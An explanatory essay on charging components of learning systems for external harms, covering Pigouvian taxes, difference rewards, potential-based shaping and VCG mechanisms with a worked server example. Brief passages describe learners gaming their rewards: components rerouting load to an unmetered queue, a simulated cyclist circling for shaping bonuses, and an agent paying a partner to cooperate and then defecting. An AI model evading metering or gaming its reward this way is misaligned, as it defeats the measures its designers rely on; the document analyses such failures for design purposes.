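# Cost feedback in learning systems: can internal charges make a component's incentives track the goals of the whole?

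## What a cost-feedback loop is and what it must achieve

A cost-feedback loop charges one part of a learning system for the harm it does to the rest, so that the part learns to do less harm. The loop measures what the part does, converts the measurement into a charge, and subtracts the charge from whatever the part is learning to increase. Engineers use such loops to make language models write shorter answers. Researchers use them to steer groups of trained agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a task) out of situations in which each agent benefits from actions that leave the whole group worse off.

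The idea has roots in economics and early artificial intelligence. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the British economist Pigou collected cases in which one person's business harms outsiders who cannot claim compensation, such as factory smoke that dirties a town's washing or rabbits from one estate that overrun the next. He called these harms "uncharged disservices" and proposed taxes to correct them. By the early 1960s, AI researchers had met a related difficulty, the credit-assignment problem. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions but gets only one result, a win or a loss, to work out which decisions to repeat. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines the task as turning feedback into improvements of strategy. It also describes an early attempted solution, the bucket brigade, in which small procedures inside a program pass reward back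 to the ones that activated them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, still treats credit assignment as the core bottleneck, made worse now that models work through long tasks with many steps.

### Act, meter, charge, update

A component is any part of a system that learns from its own feedback, such as a policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions), one agent among several, or a sub-procedure of a larger program. Its private payoff is the quantity its learning process increases. The system-level objective, written G, is what the designer wants the whole system to maximise. A charge is needed only when the private payoff and G don't always rise and fall together.

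In each turn of the loop, the component acts and a meter records something about the action. The meter may be a sensor, a rule, a classifier, another model or a person. The loop converts the reading into a charge, often by multiplying it by a price per unit. The learning process then updates the component using its payoff minus the charge.

The update step usually relies on reinforcement learning. The component tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards. In most modern systems the shift follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the component's internal numbers (its weights) would raise the expected reward fastest. The component can learn without working out why an action brought a high reward. One family of methods credits each reward to every action that came before it, and the undeserved credit averages out over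 many trials. A charge reduces the reward, so the actions that incurred it become rarer.

The effect of a cost-feedback loop depends heavily on what its meter counts. The language-model agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) work under a budget of turns, calls to outside tools, or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The token meter counts everything the model generates, including its reasoning, but not the text that the environment returns. An agent that requests a very long document therefore uses none of its token budget to read it, although reading also takes computing time.

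### Charges in training and posted prices

A designer can charge a component while it learns or while it works, and the response comes about differently in each case.

A training charge changes a component's weights, and the component may never be told that the charge exists. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the purpose of a training reward as getting the model to internalise it, so that the change in behaviour lasts. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model with a penalty on extra tokens, which was heavy on questions the model usually solved and light on those it usually failed. Average token use fell by half without a significant loss of performance. The finished model is not told about the penalty when it gets a question. It writes less because training made short answers to easy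 questions more likely.

A posted price works at run time. The component receives the price, or its remaining budget, as information, which has an effect only if the component takes it into account when choosing. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduced a module that adds a note to the model's working text at every step, listing how many calls of each tool have been used and how many remain. The module involves no further training. A budget is a limit rather than a price, but it also relies on the model to take the information into account. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, bases its case for holding AI agents themselves liable on the same kind of response. It argues that goal-directed agents already adjust to the costs around them, for instance by moving work to the cloud when old hardware makes a tool slow, so they should adjust to legal penalties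 too. The paper expresses less confidence in training, which it compares to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors, because the puppy may learn to avoid only the living room and still use the bedroom.

Models' responses to posted costs vary more than that argument suggests. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave models a stream of 60 problems from eight families and let them build at most three reusable tools. Three families recurred often and five rarely, so the sensible course was to wait until a family repeated before using a tool on it. Claude Opus 4.8 made only 4% of its commitments at first sight of a family in a game with coloured balls, but 92% when a commitment required writing code. In a variant that attached a visible cost to each commitment, the choices of the model tested changed with the cost in the ball game but not when it had to write code.

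### Two components on one server

An invented example, which comes from no published experiment, makes the arithmetic of a charge visible. Components A and B run jobs on a shared server. A chooses a load x and B a load y, and they earn:

A: 15x − x² − 0.5xy

B: 15y − y² − 0.5xy

Each unit of load brings in 15. The squared term is the congestion a component causes itself, and the last term is the slowdown from the other component's jobs. The sum of the two payoffs is G = 15x + 15y − x² − y² − xy.

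Without a charge, A adds load as long as one more unit raises its own payoff. That marginal gain is 15 − 2x − 0.5y, and B's has the same form, so both reach zero at a load of 6 each. Each component then earns 36, for a total of 72. The marginal gain to G from A's load is smaller, 15 − 2x − y, and with equal loads it reaches zero at 5 each, where the total is 75. The difference between the two expressions, 0.5y, is the external cost, which is the slowdown that A's extra unit causes for B and that A's payoff leaves out. Because of this omission, the loads don't stay at 5 without a charge. If both run at 5 and A moves up to 6, A gains 1.5, B loses 2.5, and G drops by 1.

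At the best loads, the external cost of one more unit is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the loop charges each component 2.5 per unit of load, A's marginal gain becomes 12.5 − 2x − 0.5y, and both components settle at 5. Moving from 5 to 6 now gains A 1.5 before the charge and adds 2.5 in charges, so A loses 1, the same amount as G. This charge is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that one more unit does to others, measured at the level of activity that is best for the whole. Each component keeps 25 after paying, down from 36 without the charge, but G does not include the charge, which is only bookkeeping.

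The components don't need to solve any equations to reach a load of 5. At a load of 6 and a price of 2.5, the marginal gain is −2.5, so a gradient learner lowers its load. With a step size of one tenth, both loads fall from 6 to 5.75, then to about 5.56, and continue towards 5.

| Price per unit | Load of each | Total value G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 72 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 73.92 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 75 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 73.92 |
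| 5 | 4 | 72 |

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax on AI activity leaves part of the harm unpriced if it is below the marginal external cost. The row for a price of 1 shows this effect. Overcharging does as much damage here. At a price of 5, the system is back at 72, the same as with no charge.

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) write in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* that the authority levying such a tax needs enough information to set the price quite accurately and the power to make agents pay. A designer who writes the training signal has this power almost automatically, since a component in training cannot decline a subtraction from its reward. But the designer finds the information as hard to get as a government does. In *LOPT* (2023), a central "Tax Planner" addresses the information problem by learning what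 tax or allowance to give each agent in a group. In the experiments, this eased conflicts between individual and collective gain.

### When a charge succeeds

A cost-feedback loop succeeds if any change that raises a component's payoff after charges, with the other components held fixed, also raises G. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, call a system "factored" when the converse holds too, so that such a change raises the component's payoff if and only if it raises G. They warn that private payoffs can conflict with G even when G is their sum, as happens with the uncharged server. Their own example has two network routers with one packet each. A shared link costs the cube of its load, and each router also has a private route that costs 2. A router on its own should take the shared link, at a cost of 1. If both routers choose as though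 they were alone, they incur a total cost of 8, whereas the private routes would have cost 4 in total.

By this standard, the flat price of 2.5 is only a partial success. If B's load is fixed at 6, A's payoff after charges peaks at a load of 4.75, while G peaks at 4.5, so a move from 4.5 to 4.75 raises A's payoff but lowers G. A charge of 0.5xy, the entire slowdown that A causes B, removes this mismatch. A's payoff then differs from G only by 15y − y², which A cannot affect. Researchers call such a payoff a difference reward.

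A system that passes the test can still settle at a point where changing any one component wouldn't help but changing several together would, because the test covers only one component at a time. The server can't get stuck this way, because its G has only one peak.

The test also doesn't measure how hard a payoff is to learn from. A designer could pass it trivially by using G itself as every component's payoff. But in a large system, each component's effect on G is obscured by the effects of all the others, so the component has little to learn from. *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines "learnability" as the sensitivity of an agent's payoff to its own actions rather than to those of other agents. Perfect learnability and perfect agreement with G are generally incompatible, according to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*.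 A designer may therefore do better with a charge that fails the test slightly but gives the component a clear signal.

A running system passes the test only if the charge is the right function of the harm, the meter measures the harm, and the learner responds by avoiding the harm. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Whether a charge is the right function depends on what G contains. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) analyses a model whose reward is its accuracy minus a fixed price λ for each reasoning token. The model stops reasoning when one more token would add exactly λ to its accuracy. Accuracy has not yet peaked at that point, and the paper calls this premature compression. If G contains only accuracy, that description is correct, and any positive λ is too high. If G also includes computing time and λ matches its cost, the model stops at the right point.

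Even a correct price can fail if the load is measured inaccurately. If the server's meter registers only half of each load, a price of 2.5 works like a price of 1.25, the components settle at 5.5 each, and the total is 74.25.

Suppose the meter is accurate for every job in the main queue, but a component finds an unmetered side queue. It can cut its charge to zero by either shedding its load or rerouting it, but only rerouting keeps the income. Once both components have found the side queue, they return to a load of 6 each and a total of 72, while the meter shows no load. This is evasion, in which the metered cost falls but the true cost does not. The update step reinforces whatever raised the payoff after charges, so it does not prevent evasion.

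All of this assumes that someone can state how much harm an action did. On the server that is easy, because B's payoff includes the harm as an explicit term, 0.5xy. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) compare the side effects of a powerful AI system to pollution by profit-maximising companies. One remedy they discuss is to adjust the system's reward for its impact on the world, but they call how to measure that impact a major open question. Ng and colleagues recast this as the question of how to measure social harm among several learning agents. Their answer, which they describe as partial, is to use auction-like mechanisms in which the agents' own valuations determine what each of them pays.

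## Computing the charge from the harm an action causes

The simplest way to make a component's incentives track G is to give it G as its reward. Researchers call this a team reward, and the designer has no charge to calculate. Under a team reward, neither component on the server gains by changing its load from 5 while the other stays at 5.

But components learn slowly from a team reward. Suppose that A and B are one of 50 such pairs, each pair on its own server, and that G is the sum over all 50. With B at 5, A still raises G by 1 when it cuts its load from 6 to 5, but the components on the other 49 servers are trying out different loads too. If the total on each of those servers varies independently from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 7, which hides A's gain. Averaging over n trials reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so A needs 49 times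 as many trials as it would with the noise of a single server.

Teams of language models have the same difficulty. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) warns that a shared reward at the end of a task obscures what each agent contributed and can encourage free-riding. An agent that added nothing to a correct answer receives the same reward as the agent that found it.

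### Subtracting a default

A difference reward removes much of this noise. It compares G as it turned out with G as it would have been if one component had taken a fixed default action:

D = G(actual actions) − G(the same actions, with this component's replaced by the default)

The second term does not depend on the component's actual action. If the component switches actions while the others keep theirs, the second term stays the same, so D changes by exactly as much as G. D and G therefore rank the component's actions in the same order.

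On the server, take a load of 0 as A's default:

G(x, y) = 15x + 15y − x² − y² − xy

G(0, y) = 15y − y²

D = 15x − x² − xy

This is A's uncharged payoff minus 0.5xy, so the implied charge is the whole slowdown that A causes B. When both components run at 5, the charge is 12.5, the same as a flat price of 2.5 on five units. Setting the right flat price required working out the best loads first, but the charge of 0.5xy rises and falls with B's load, so the components can find the load of 5 themselves. In the system of 50 servers, the subtraction also removes the other 49 totals, which appear in both terms.

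A different default changes the level of A's reward but not how it ranks A's actions. With a default load of 4, A's difference reward is 15x − x² − xy − 44 + 4y, and neither of the new terms, −44 and 4y, contains x. Because of the 4y term, the default does affect how much A's reward varies with B's load.

### Signal, noise and the choice of default

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, require a system to be factored, so that each component's reward agrees with G, and its rewards to have high learnability, which they define as a ratio:

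learnability = (response of the reward to the component's own action) ÷ (response of the reward to everyone else's actions)

Each response is measured by the size of a gradient. On the server, with every load at 6, one more unit from any component changes G by −3. With a default of 0, A's difference reward also changes by −3 when A adds a unit, but by −6 when B does. With a default of 5, B's extra unit changes A's reward by only −1, because the reward includes only the slowdown from A's one unit above the default.

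| A's reward | Learnability, one server (2 components) | Learnability, 50 servers (100 components) |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 0.10 |
| Difference reward, default 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference reward, default 5 | 3 | 3 |

A difference reward with a poor default is harder to learn from than G itself in the two-component system, but easier in the larger one. This agrees with a theorem of Wolpert and colleagues that the gain in learnability should be large when the component is a small part of the whole.

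The difference reward with a fixed default is called the Wonderful Life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never lived. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, add the Aristocrat utility, which subtracts from G its average over all the actions the component might have taken. Under mild approximations, no other difference reward has higher learnability. If A is equally likely to choose a load of 4, 5 or 6, its Aristocrat utility at a load of 5 is 0.67 whatever B does. Its drawback is that someone has to calculate the average.

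Wolpert and colleagues tested the Wonderful Life utility on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people choose when to visit a bar that is pleasant only with the right number of guests. Each week, 168 agents each picked one of seven nights. A night with n guests was worth n·e^(−n/6), which peaks at six guests. There were four times as many agents as needed to put six on every night, so the best arrangement has six guests on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

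One group of agents received the team reward and another the Wonderful Life utility. In a third group, each agent received an equal share of the value of the night it attended. With n guests, that share is e^(−n/6), which is always positive and highest on the emptiest night, so agents kept moving to quieter nights until every night was overcrowded. A seventh guest lowers a night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, and so receives −0.03 under the Wonderful Life utility. A guest on the crowded night barely changes its value and receives about 0, so staying there is better than becoming the seventh guest on another night.

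In a typical run, the average weekly value after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the Wonderful Life utility, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares, out of a maximum of 13.24. In results averaged over 50 runs, the team reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the Wonderful Life utility. In a variant where only one night counted, the team reward took five times as long. The Wonderful Life utility also required less communication, because each agent needed to know only the attendance on its own night.

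The choice of subtracted term can greatly affect performance, as Tumer and Wolpert found in an experiment with faulty measuring devices. They assigned an agent to each of 100 devices. Each agent decided whether to include its device in a group, and the aim was for the group's errors to average out to zero. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, agents with the Aristocrat utility did best, agents with the team reward did poorly, and a simple greedy search fell in between. The Aristocrat utility's advantage over greedy search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of 20 at 1,000 devices. Agents with the Wonderful Life utility, which had a fixed default, did not exploit the larger choice of devices in this way.

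Both experiments are favourable cases. The same choice comes up again and again, and the designer has an exact formula for G.

### What the designer has to know

To compute a difference reward, the designer must evaluate G for a situation that did not happen, which can be easy with a formula for G. Wolpert and colleagues set the component's entries in the record of events to a default value and evaluate G on the edited record, without working out how events would have unfolded.

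The edit must also cover everything the component's action influenced. Suppose a heavy load from A on Monday makes B postpone jobs to Tuesday. If the designer resets only A's load, B's Tuesday load still depends on what A did, so the second term is no longer constant and the difference reward may stop agreeing with G.

Without a formula, the designer can rerun the system with one action changed or use a model to predict the result, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* explains. Rerunning a physical system is difficult or impossible. A team of language models that communicates only in writing is easier to rerun, because the written record can contain everything that affects what happens next.

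Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use this property in a method called C3. C3 returns to the point where one agent wrote a message, samples alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. A message's score is the average result that followed it minus the average result of the alternatives. This is close to the Aristocrat utility, since it compares the message with what the agent might plausibly have written instead of an arbitrary default.

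In a team of two agents, C3 ranked alternative messages after rerunning each one four times. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns, and two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. For a model trained on the same runs to predict each message's value, the correlation was 0.29. Chen and colleagues also trained the team with C3, and the team scored 8.28 points higher on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 than it did with the stronger rival method they tested. The written record was complete in all these tasks. If an agent's actions change something outside the record, such as a live website, a rerun may start from the wrong state and the guarantee no longer holds.

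Deleting an agent's message is a simpler default. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* credits each agent with the difference between the team's results with and without it. This often improved two-agent reasoning, although the gains varied across models and datasets. Chen and colleagues prove that deletion shifts the credit of every alternative message at one point in the task by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. But the shifts differ between points, so a designer can't safely compare credits across agents or stages of a task.

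Reruns also take computing time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that estimating such credit takes more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows. With only eight reruns per problem and five messages to evaluate, C3 cannot try even two alternatives for each message, so it has nothing to compare. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random draws in the actual and the alternative run, so that much of the noise they share cancels in the subtraction. The method requires outside tools that return the same answer each time, or stored copies of their answers.

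Difference rewards can also undervalue redundant components. If two checkers both catch an error, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of zero even though the team needs one of them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* lists a method called SCAR that uses Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a component's contribution over every order in which the team could be assembled, so each checker receives half the credit. But if checking uses a lot of resources, that credit may keep both checkers working when G would be higher with only one.

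All of these calculations take G as given, and assume that it measures what the designer cares about and that the designer can see what it depends on. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* argues that a designer who writes the agents' entire reward functions does not need auctions or other devices to elicit honest reports. The designer loses that advantage when G depends on valuations that only the components know.

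### Charges that a learner sets

When nobody can compute the harm directly, another learner can try to find a charge that works. Two research groups tested this idea in a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, for a penalty of 1, so that the other can leave through a door and receive a reward of 10, which makes the best total 9. In the three-player version, two agents must pull the lever, and the best total is 8. Agents that learn only from their own rewards fail at both versions, because an agent that pulls the lever receives only the penalty.

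The tax planner in *LOPT* takes as input the state of the game and every agent's action. It sets a tax rate on each agent's reward and decides what share of the collected tax each agent receives as an allowance. The planner is a reinforcement learner whose reward is the sum of the agents' rewards, with a penalty when taxes and allowances don't balance. In Escape Room, the agents came close to the best total rewards and finished in a single step. The planner taxed the agent that left through the door and gave allowances to the ones that pulled the lever.

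In Cleanup, a harder game, agents are rewarded for harvesting apples, which stop growing if nobody clears waste from a river. Clearing the waste earns no reward. With five agents under the tax planner, one became a full-time cleaner, two split their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two only harvested. The harvesters paid heavy taxes, and the cleaner received large allowances.

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorems are. *LOPT* defines an agent's externality as the shortfall in the group's total when that agent departs from the best joint plan and the others follow it. On the server, with B at 5, A's move from 5 to 6 lowers G by 1, so the charge would be 1. A gains 1.5 from the move, so it would still be 0.5 ahead. This is because the shortfall already subtracts A's gain from B's loss, whereas a Pigouvian tax would charge A for all of B's loss. The paper's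 proofs also ignore the agents' influence on one another. The experiments don't depend on the definition, because the planner adjusts its rates to raise the group's total. The method requires a central planner that observes every agent, and reducing the computation it needs is one of the paper's stated aims for future work.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, dispense with the planner and let agents pay each other. The payments are rewards for helpful actions instead of charges for harmful ones. An ordinary learner has trouble discovering when to pay, because a payment today changes the recipient's behaviour only after many rounds of learning. Their method, LIO, gives each agent a separate payment function and follows a payment through the recipient's next learning step:

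effect of a payment rule on the payer = (effect of the rule on the recipient's updated policy) × (effect of that policy on the payer's own reward)

The payer adjusts its payment rule to increase its own reward, minus a cost for the payments it makes. To compute this adjustment, it needs to know or estimate how the recipient learns. Groups of LIO agents came close to the best total reward in both versions of Escape Room. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other harvested and paid it, and their total reward approached that of a centrally trained pair. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents with payment added as an extra action solved Escape Room in some runs and failed in others.

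LIO was less reliable when *LOPT* compared it with the method that paper proposes. Its results in Escape Room were near the best but unstable. In Cleanup, *LOPT* let agents turn freely, which the original LIO tests had not allowed, and LIO failed to learn efficient behaviour.

LIO also has no built-in connection to G, since each agent pays others to do whatever benefits it. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and then defected. Their joint reward was near −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. The paper leaves open how to prevent this exploitation. Recipients in LIO cannot refuse a payment, and the cost of paying may drive payments to zero before any benefit becomes measurable.

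### Gradients as prices

If the designer knows G as a smooth formula, they can find the right marginal charge by differentiating it. Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, computes each agent's price with backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients in neural networks. A planner who knows the system's loss, the quantity to minimise, sends each agent the negative slope of that loss with respect to the agent's action. The agent subtracts its own marginal cost, which the planner never sees, and adjusts its action in the direction of the result.

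Grassi's example has two agents whose outputs, x₁ and x₂, should add up to a target T. The system's loss is (x₁ + x₂ − T)², and the first agent also has a private cost of λx₁². The planner sends both agents the price −2(x₁ + x₂ − T), from which the first agent subtracts 2λx₁. Both signals reach zero only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = T. The agent with no private cost therefore produces all the output, although the planner never learned λ.

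The proof resembles the argument for difference rewards. Each agent's total payment is the negative of the system's loss plus a term that does not depend on its own action. Its payoff is this payment minus its own cost, which differs from the negative of the global loss (the system's loss plus everyone's costs) only by terms the agent cannot affect. So any action that is best for the agent, given what the others do, is also best for the whole. If the global loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the only stable outcome is the global optimum.

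In a simulation with 100 identical agents, the system's loss was 9.1 times lower with the prices than when each agent bore its own cost and a hundredth of that loss. It was only 1.6 times lower with five producers that had different costs. When the loss had several low points, the agents settled in one where the loss was 62% higher than at the best point, but still 45% lower than without the prices.

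Gradient prices also work only if the steps are small enough. On the server, if both components start at a load of 6 and follow the slope of G with a step size of 0.7 instead of 0.1, their loads fall to 3.9, rise to 6.21, and keep swinging further from 5. Grassi finds that when the loss depends on the sum of all agents' outputs, the largest safe step shrinks in proportion to the number of agents, so larger systems need more rounds. The method doesn't work for yes-or-no actions, which have no slope. If the planner also knows every agent's cost and can dictate actions, the prices add no information and only divide up the computation.

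### Charges that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Designers also add rewards and penalties to make a task easier to learn, when there is no external harm to correct. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which behaviour is best. In a university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that receives a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching its goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, the bicycle collects more reward by circling forever than by reaching the goal. This happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

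Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the shaping rewards that are safe from this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. The learner multiplies a reward by γ once for each step until the reward arrives. A negative F is a charge. The theorem is that shaping of this form never changes which behaviour is best.

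The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the sum reduces to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. (This cancellation requires either bounded potentials and γ below 1, or a task that always ends in a state with zero potential.) The extra rewards therefore shift the value of every course of action from s₀ by the same amount, and the best one stays best. As Klassen notes, a nearly best one also stays nearly best.

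The bicycle's bonus fails because it has no matching penalty. If moving towards the goal adds 3 to the reward and moving away subtracts 3, riding in a full circle gains nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a designer knows nothing else about the task, only potential-based shaping can guarantee that the best behaviour remains the best.

A good potential estimates how much reward lies ahead. In one test, a learner crossed a grid at a cost of 1 per step, and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 approximates the remaining cost, and the potential was the negative of that number. With a perfect estimate, the learner could judge a move without waiting until the end of the task, because the shaped reward for that move would on average already reflect all its later consequences.

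The theorem also implies that some charges cannot correct an external harm. Suppose the loop charges A 2.5 whenever it adds a unit of load and refunds 2.5 whenever it removes one. Without discounting, this is a potential-based charge, with a potential of −2.5 for each unit of load. If A starts and finishes with no load, the charges and refunds cancel, and A's best load is the same as with no charge. The Pigouvian price of 2.5 applies to every unit in every period the unit runs and is not refunded, so it can bring the load down from 6 to 5.

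## Charging components whose valuations only they know

Suppose that only B knows how much A's load slows it down, so the designer cannot calculate A's difference reward. The loop can charge A whatever cost B reports, but B then gains by exaggerating. If both components pay the true charge of 0.5xy, each load settles at 5 and B keeps 25. If B reports twice its true cost, A's charge doubles, and the loads settle at 3 for A and 6 for B. B now keeps 36, while G falls from 75 to 72. The same problem arises when a planner pays agents whatever costs they report. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) points out that a rational agent then asks for more than its true cost.

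Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which participants do best by reporting honestly. Its best-known rule is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973.

### Paying for the loss that one's presence causes

Each component first reports its valuation, a number for every possible outcome. (On the server, an outcome is a pair of loads.) The mechanism adds up the reports and chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each component then makes a Clarke payment, which is the loss that its presence causes the others:

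A's payment = (best total the others could reach without A) − (the others' total in the chosen outcome)

If A and B report truthfully, the mechanism sets a load of 5 for each, and B earns 37.5. If B were alone on the server, it would run a load of 7.5 and earn 56.25. The mechanism therefore charges A the difference, 18.75, which leaves A with 18.75 of its own 37.5.

The difference reward with a default of 0 charged A only 12.5, the gap between B's 37.5 and the 50 that B would earn at the same load of 5 if A were absent. The Clarke payment is 6.25 higher because it also counts what B would gain by raising its load to 7.5 in A's absence. Under either charge, A's payoff differs from G only by a term that A cannot affect, which is 56.25 for the Clarke payment, so the two charges give A the same incentive at the margin.

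The proof that truthful reporting is best starts from A's payoff after the payment:

A's payoff = (A's true value for the outcome + the others' reported values for it) − (best total the others could reach without A)

A's report cannot change the last term, so A's payoff is highest when the first bracket is as large as possible. The mechanism maximises A's reported value plus the others' reported values. If A reports truthfully, that sum is the first bracket, so the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest payoff for A. No other report can increase that payoff, even if the other components misreport their values.

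Suppose A reports that each unit of load brings in 18 instead of 15. The mechanism then sets a load of 7 for A and 4 for B. A's value for the outcome rises from 37.5 to 42, so the false report would benefit A if it paid nothing. But B's earnings fall to 30, which raises A's payment to 26.25 and leaves A with 15.75, 3 less than it would get from a truthful report. G also falls by 3.

The proof requires that the reports not affect which outcomes are possible. Otherwise, a false report could make possible a better outcome that a truthful report would rule out. *Paying for Space* (2026) states this condition when it applies VCG charges to agents that must avoid colliding.

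Ng and colleagues show that no agent loses by taking part if all valuations are non-negative. But an agent that already owns something can lose. Suppose a seller values a good at 6 and a buyer values it at 10. The mechanism gives the good to the buyer, who makes a Clarke payment of 6, but the seller receives nothing. A different VCG payment rule makes both better off by paying the seller 10, but the buyer still pays only 6, so someone else has to supply the other 4.

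A payment imbalance is harmless in training, where charges are only bookkeeping, but it matters when agents spend real budgets. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) notes that no VCG rule makes payments balance. It also describes AGV, which pays each agent for the expected effect of its report on the others and collects the money from the other agents in equal shares. AGV payments always sum to zero, but an agent does best by reporting truthfully only if the others do too.

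The theorem describes a component's best report, but the component may still send a different one. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had language models bid for a single item. With one item, VCG becomes a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. They ran 30 auctions with each of two small Llama models, and the bidder with the highest value won every time. The winner always bid its exact value of 90 with Llama 4 Scout, but did so only once with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. If the other bidders' values are 40 and 65, errors of that size don't affect the outcome, but a rival with a value of 80 would beat a bid of 75. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, adds that standard truthful auctions fail if a model's valuation changes with its prompt, because the model then has no single true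 value to report.

### Agents that plan ahead

The proof covers a single decision, whereas a learning agent makes many, and today's outcome can affect both its later rewards and its later payments. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) obtains its truthfulness result by assuming that agents are myopic, meaning that they consider only the immediate transaction. Ng and colleagues instead include the future in the report. At each step, every agent submits a valuation of every joint action (a combination of one action per agent). The mechanism carries out the joint action with the highest total, the environment returns rewards, and each agent makes a Clarke payment for that step. An agent calculates its valuation v from two forecasts:

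q = expected reward from this step + expected rewards from later steps

c = expected payments at later steps

v = q − c

The paper calls q the rational q-function and c the social cost function. It defines both on the assumption that the mechanism will also choose the joint action at every later step. It leaves the current payment out of c because the mechanism charges that payment separately.

One of the paper's examples shows why agents must subtract c. A factory can make two units of a perishable product, one per step. Agents C, D and E each want one unit and value it at 100, 80 and 60, but E arrives only in time for the second step. The factory should serve C and D, in either order. Whichever one waits will have to outbid E and pay 60, so D values going first at 80 and going second at 20. If C goes first, it pays the difference, 60, for making D wait. C ends up with 40 and D with 20 in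 either order. If the agents reported q alone, going first would cost nothing, and D could get a payoff of 80 by claiming that going first was worth 81.

In a one-off VCG decision, an agent does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do. Ng and colleagues prove a weaker property for their setting, Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, which means that truthful reporting is best if the other agents are truthful too. The guarantee is weaker because q and c are forecasts of the mechanism's later choices, which depend on the other agents' later reports. If those agents are going to lie, an honest agent's forecasts are wrong. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the one-off argument applies because no later choices remain. Once truthful reporting is best at the last step, agents can forecast that step correctly, and the same argument applies to the step before.

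The agents also need to make their forecasts in the same way. In another of the paper's examples, two agents stand at the entrance to a narrow tunnel that leads to a treasure, and only one can enter. The treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If each ignores the other, they submit 100 and 90, and the right agent enters and pays 90. Suppose only the first agent anticipates the auction. It expects to pay 90 and gain 10, so it submits 10. The second agent, which values the treasure less, submits 90, wins and pays 10. If both anticipate the auction, they submit 10 and 0, and the right agent enters without paying.

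In the case that goes wrong, one agent subtracts a payment that the mechanism was going to charge anyway. The definition of c prevents this by counting only later payments, but it cannot help an agent with a short planning horizon. If the treasure is 100 steps away and the agent looks only 50 steps ahead, the agent honestly values entering the tunnel at zero.

These definitions also assume that every agent knows how the environment will respond. In practice, agents have to estimate q and c from experience. Ng and colleagues cite earlier work that found truthfulness harder to achieve when agents are still learning their own values.

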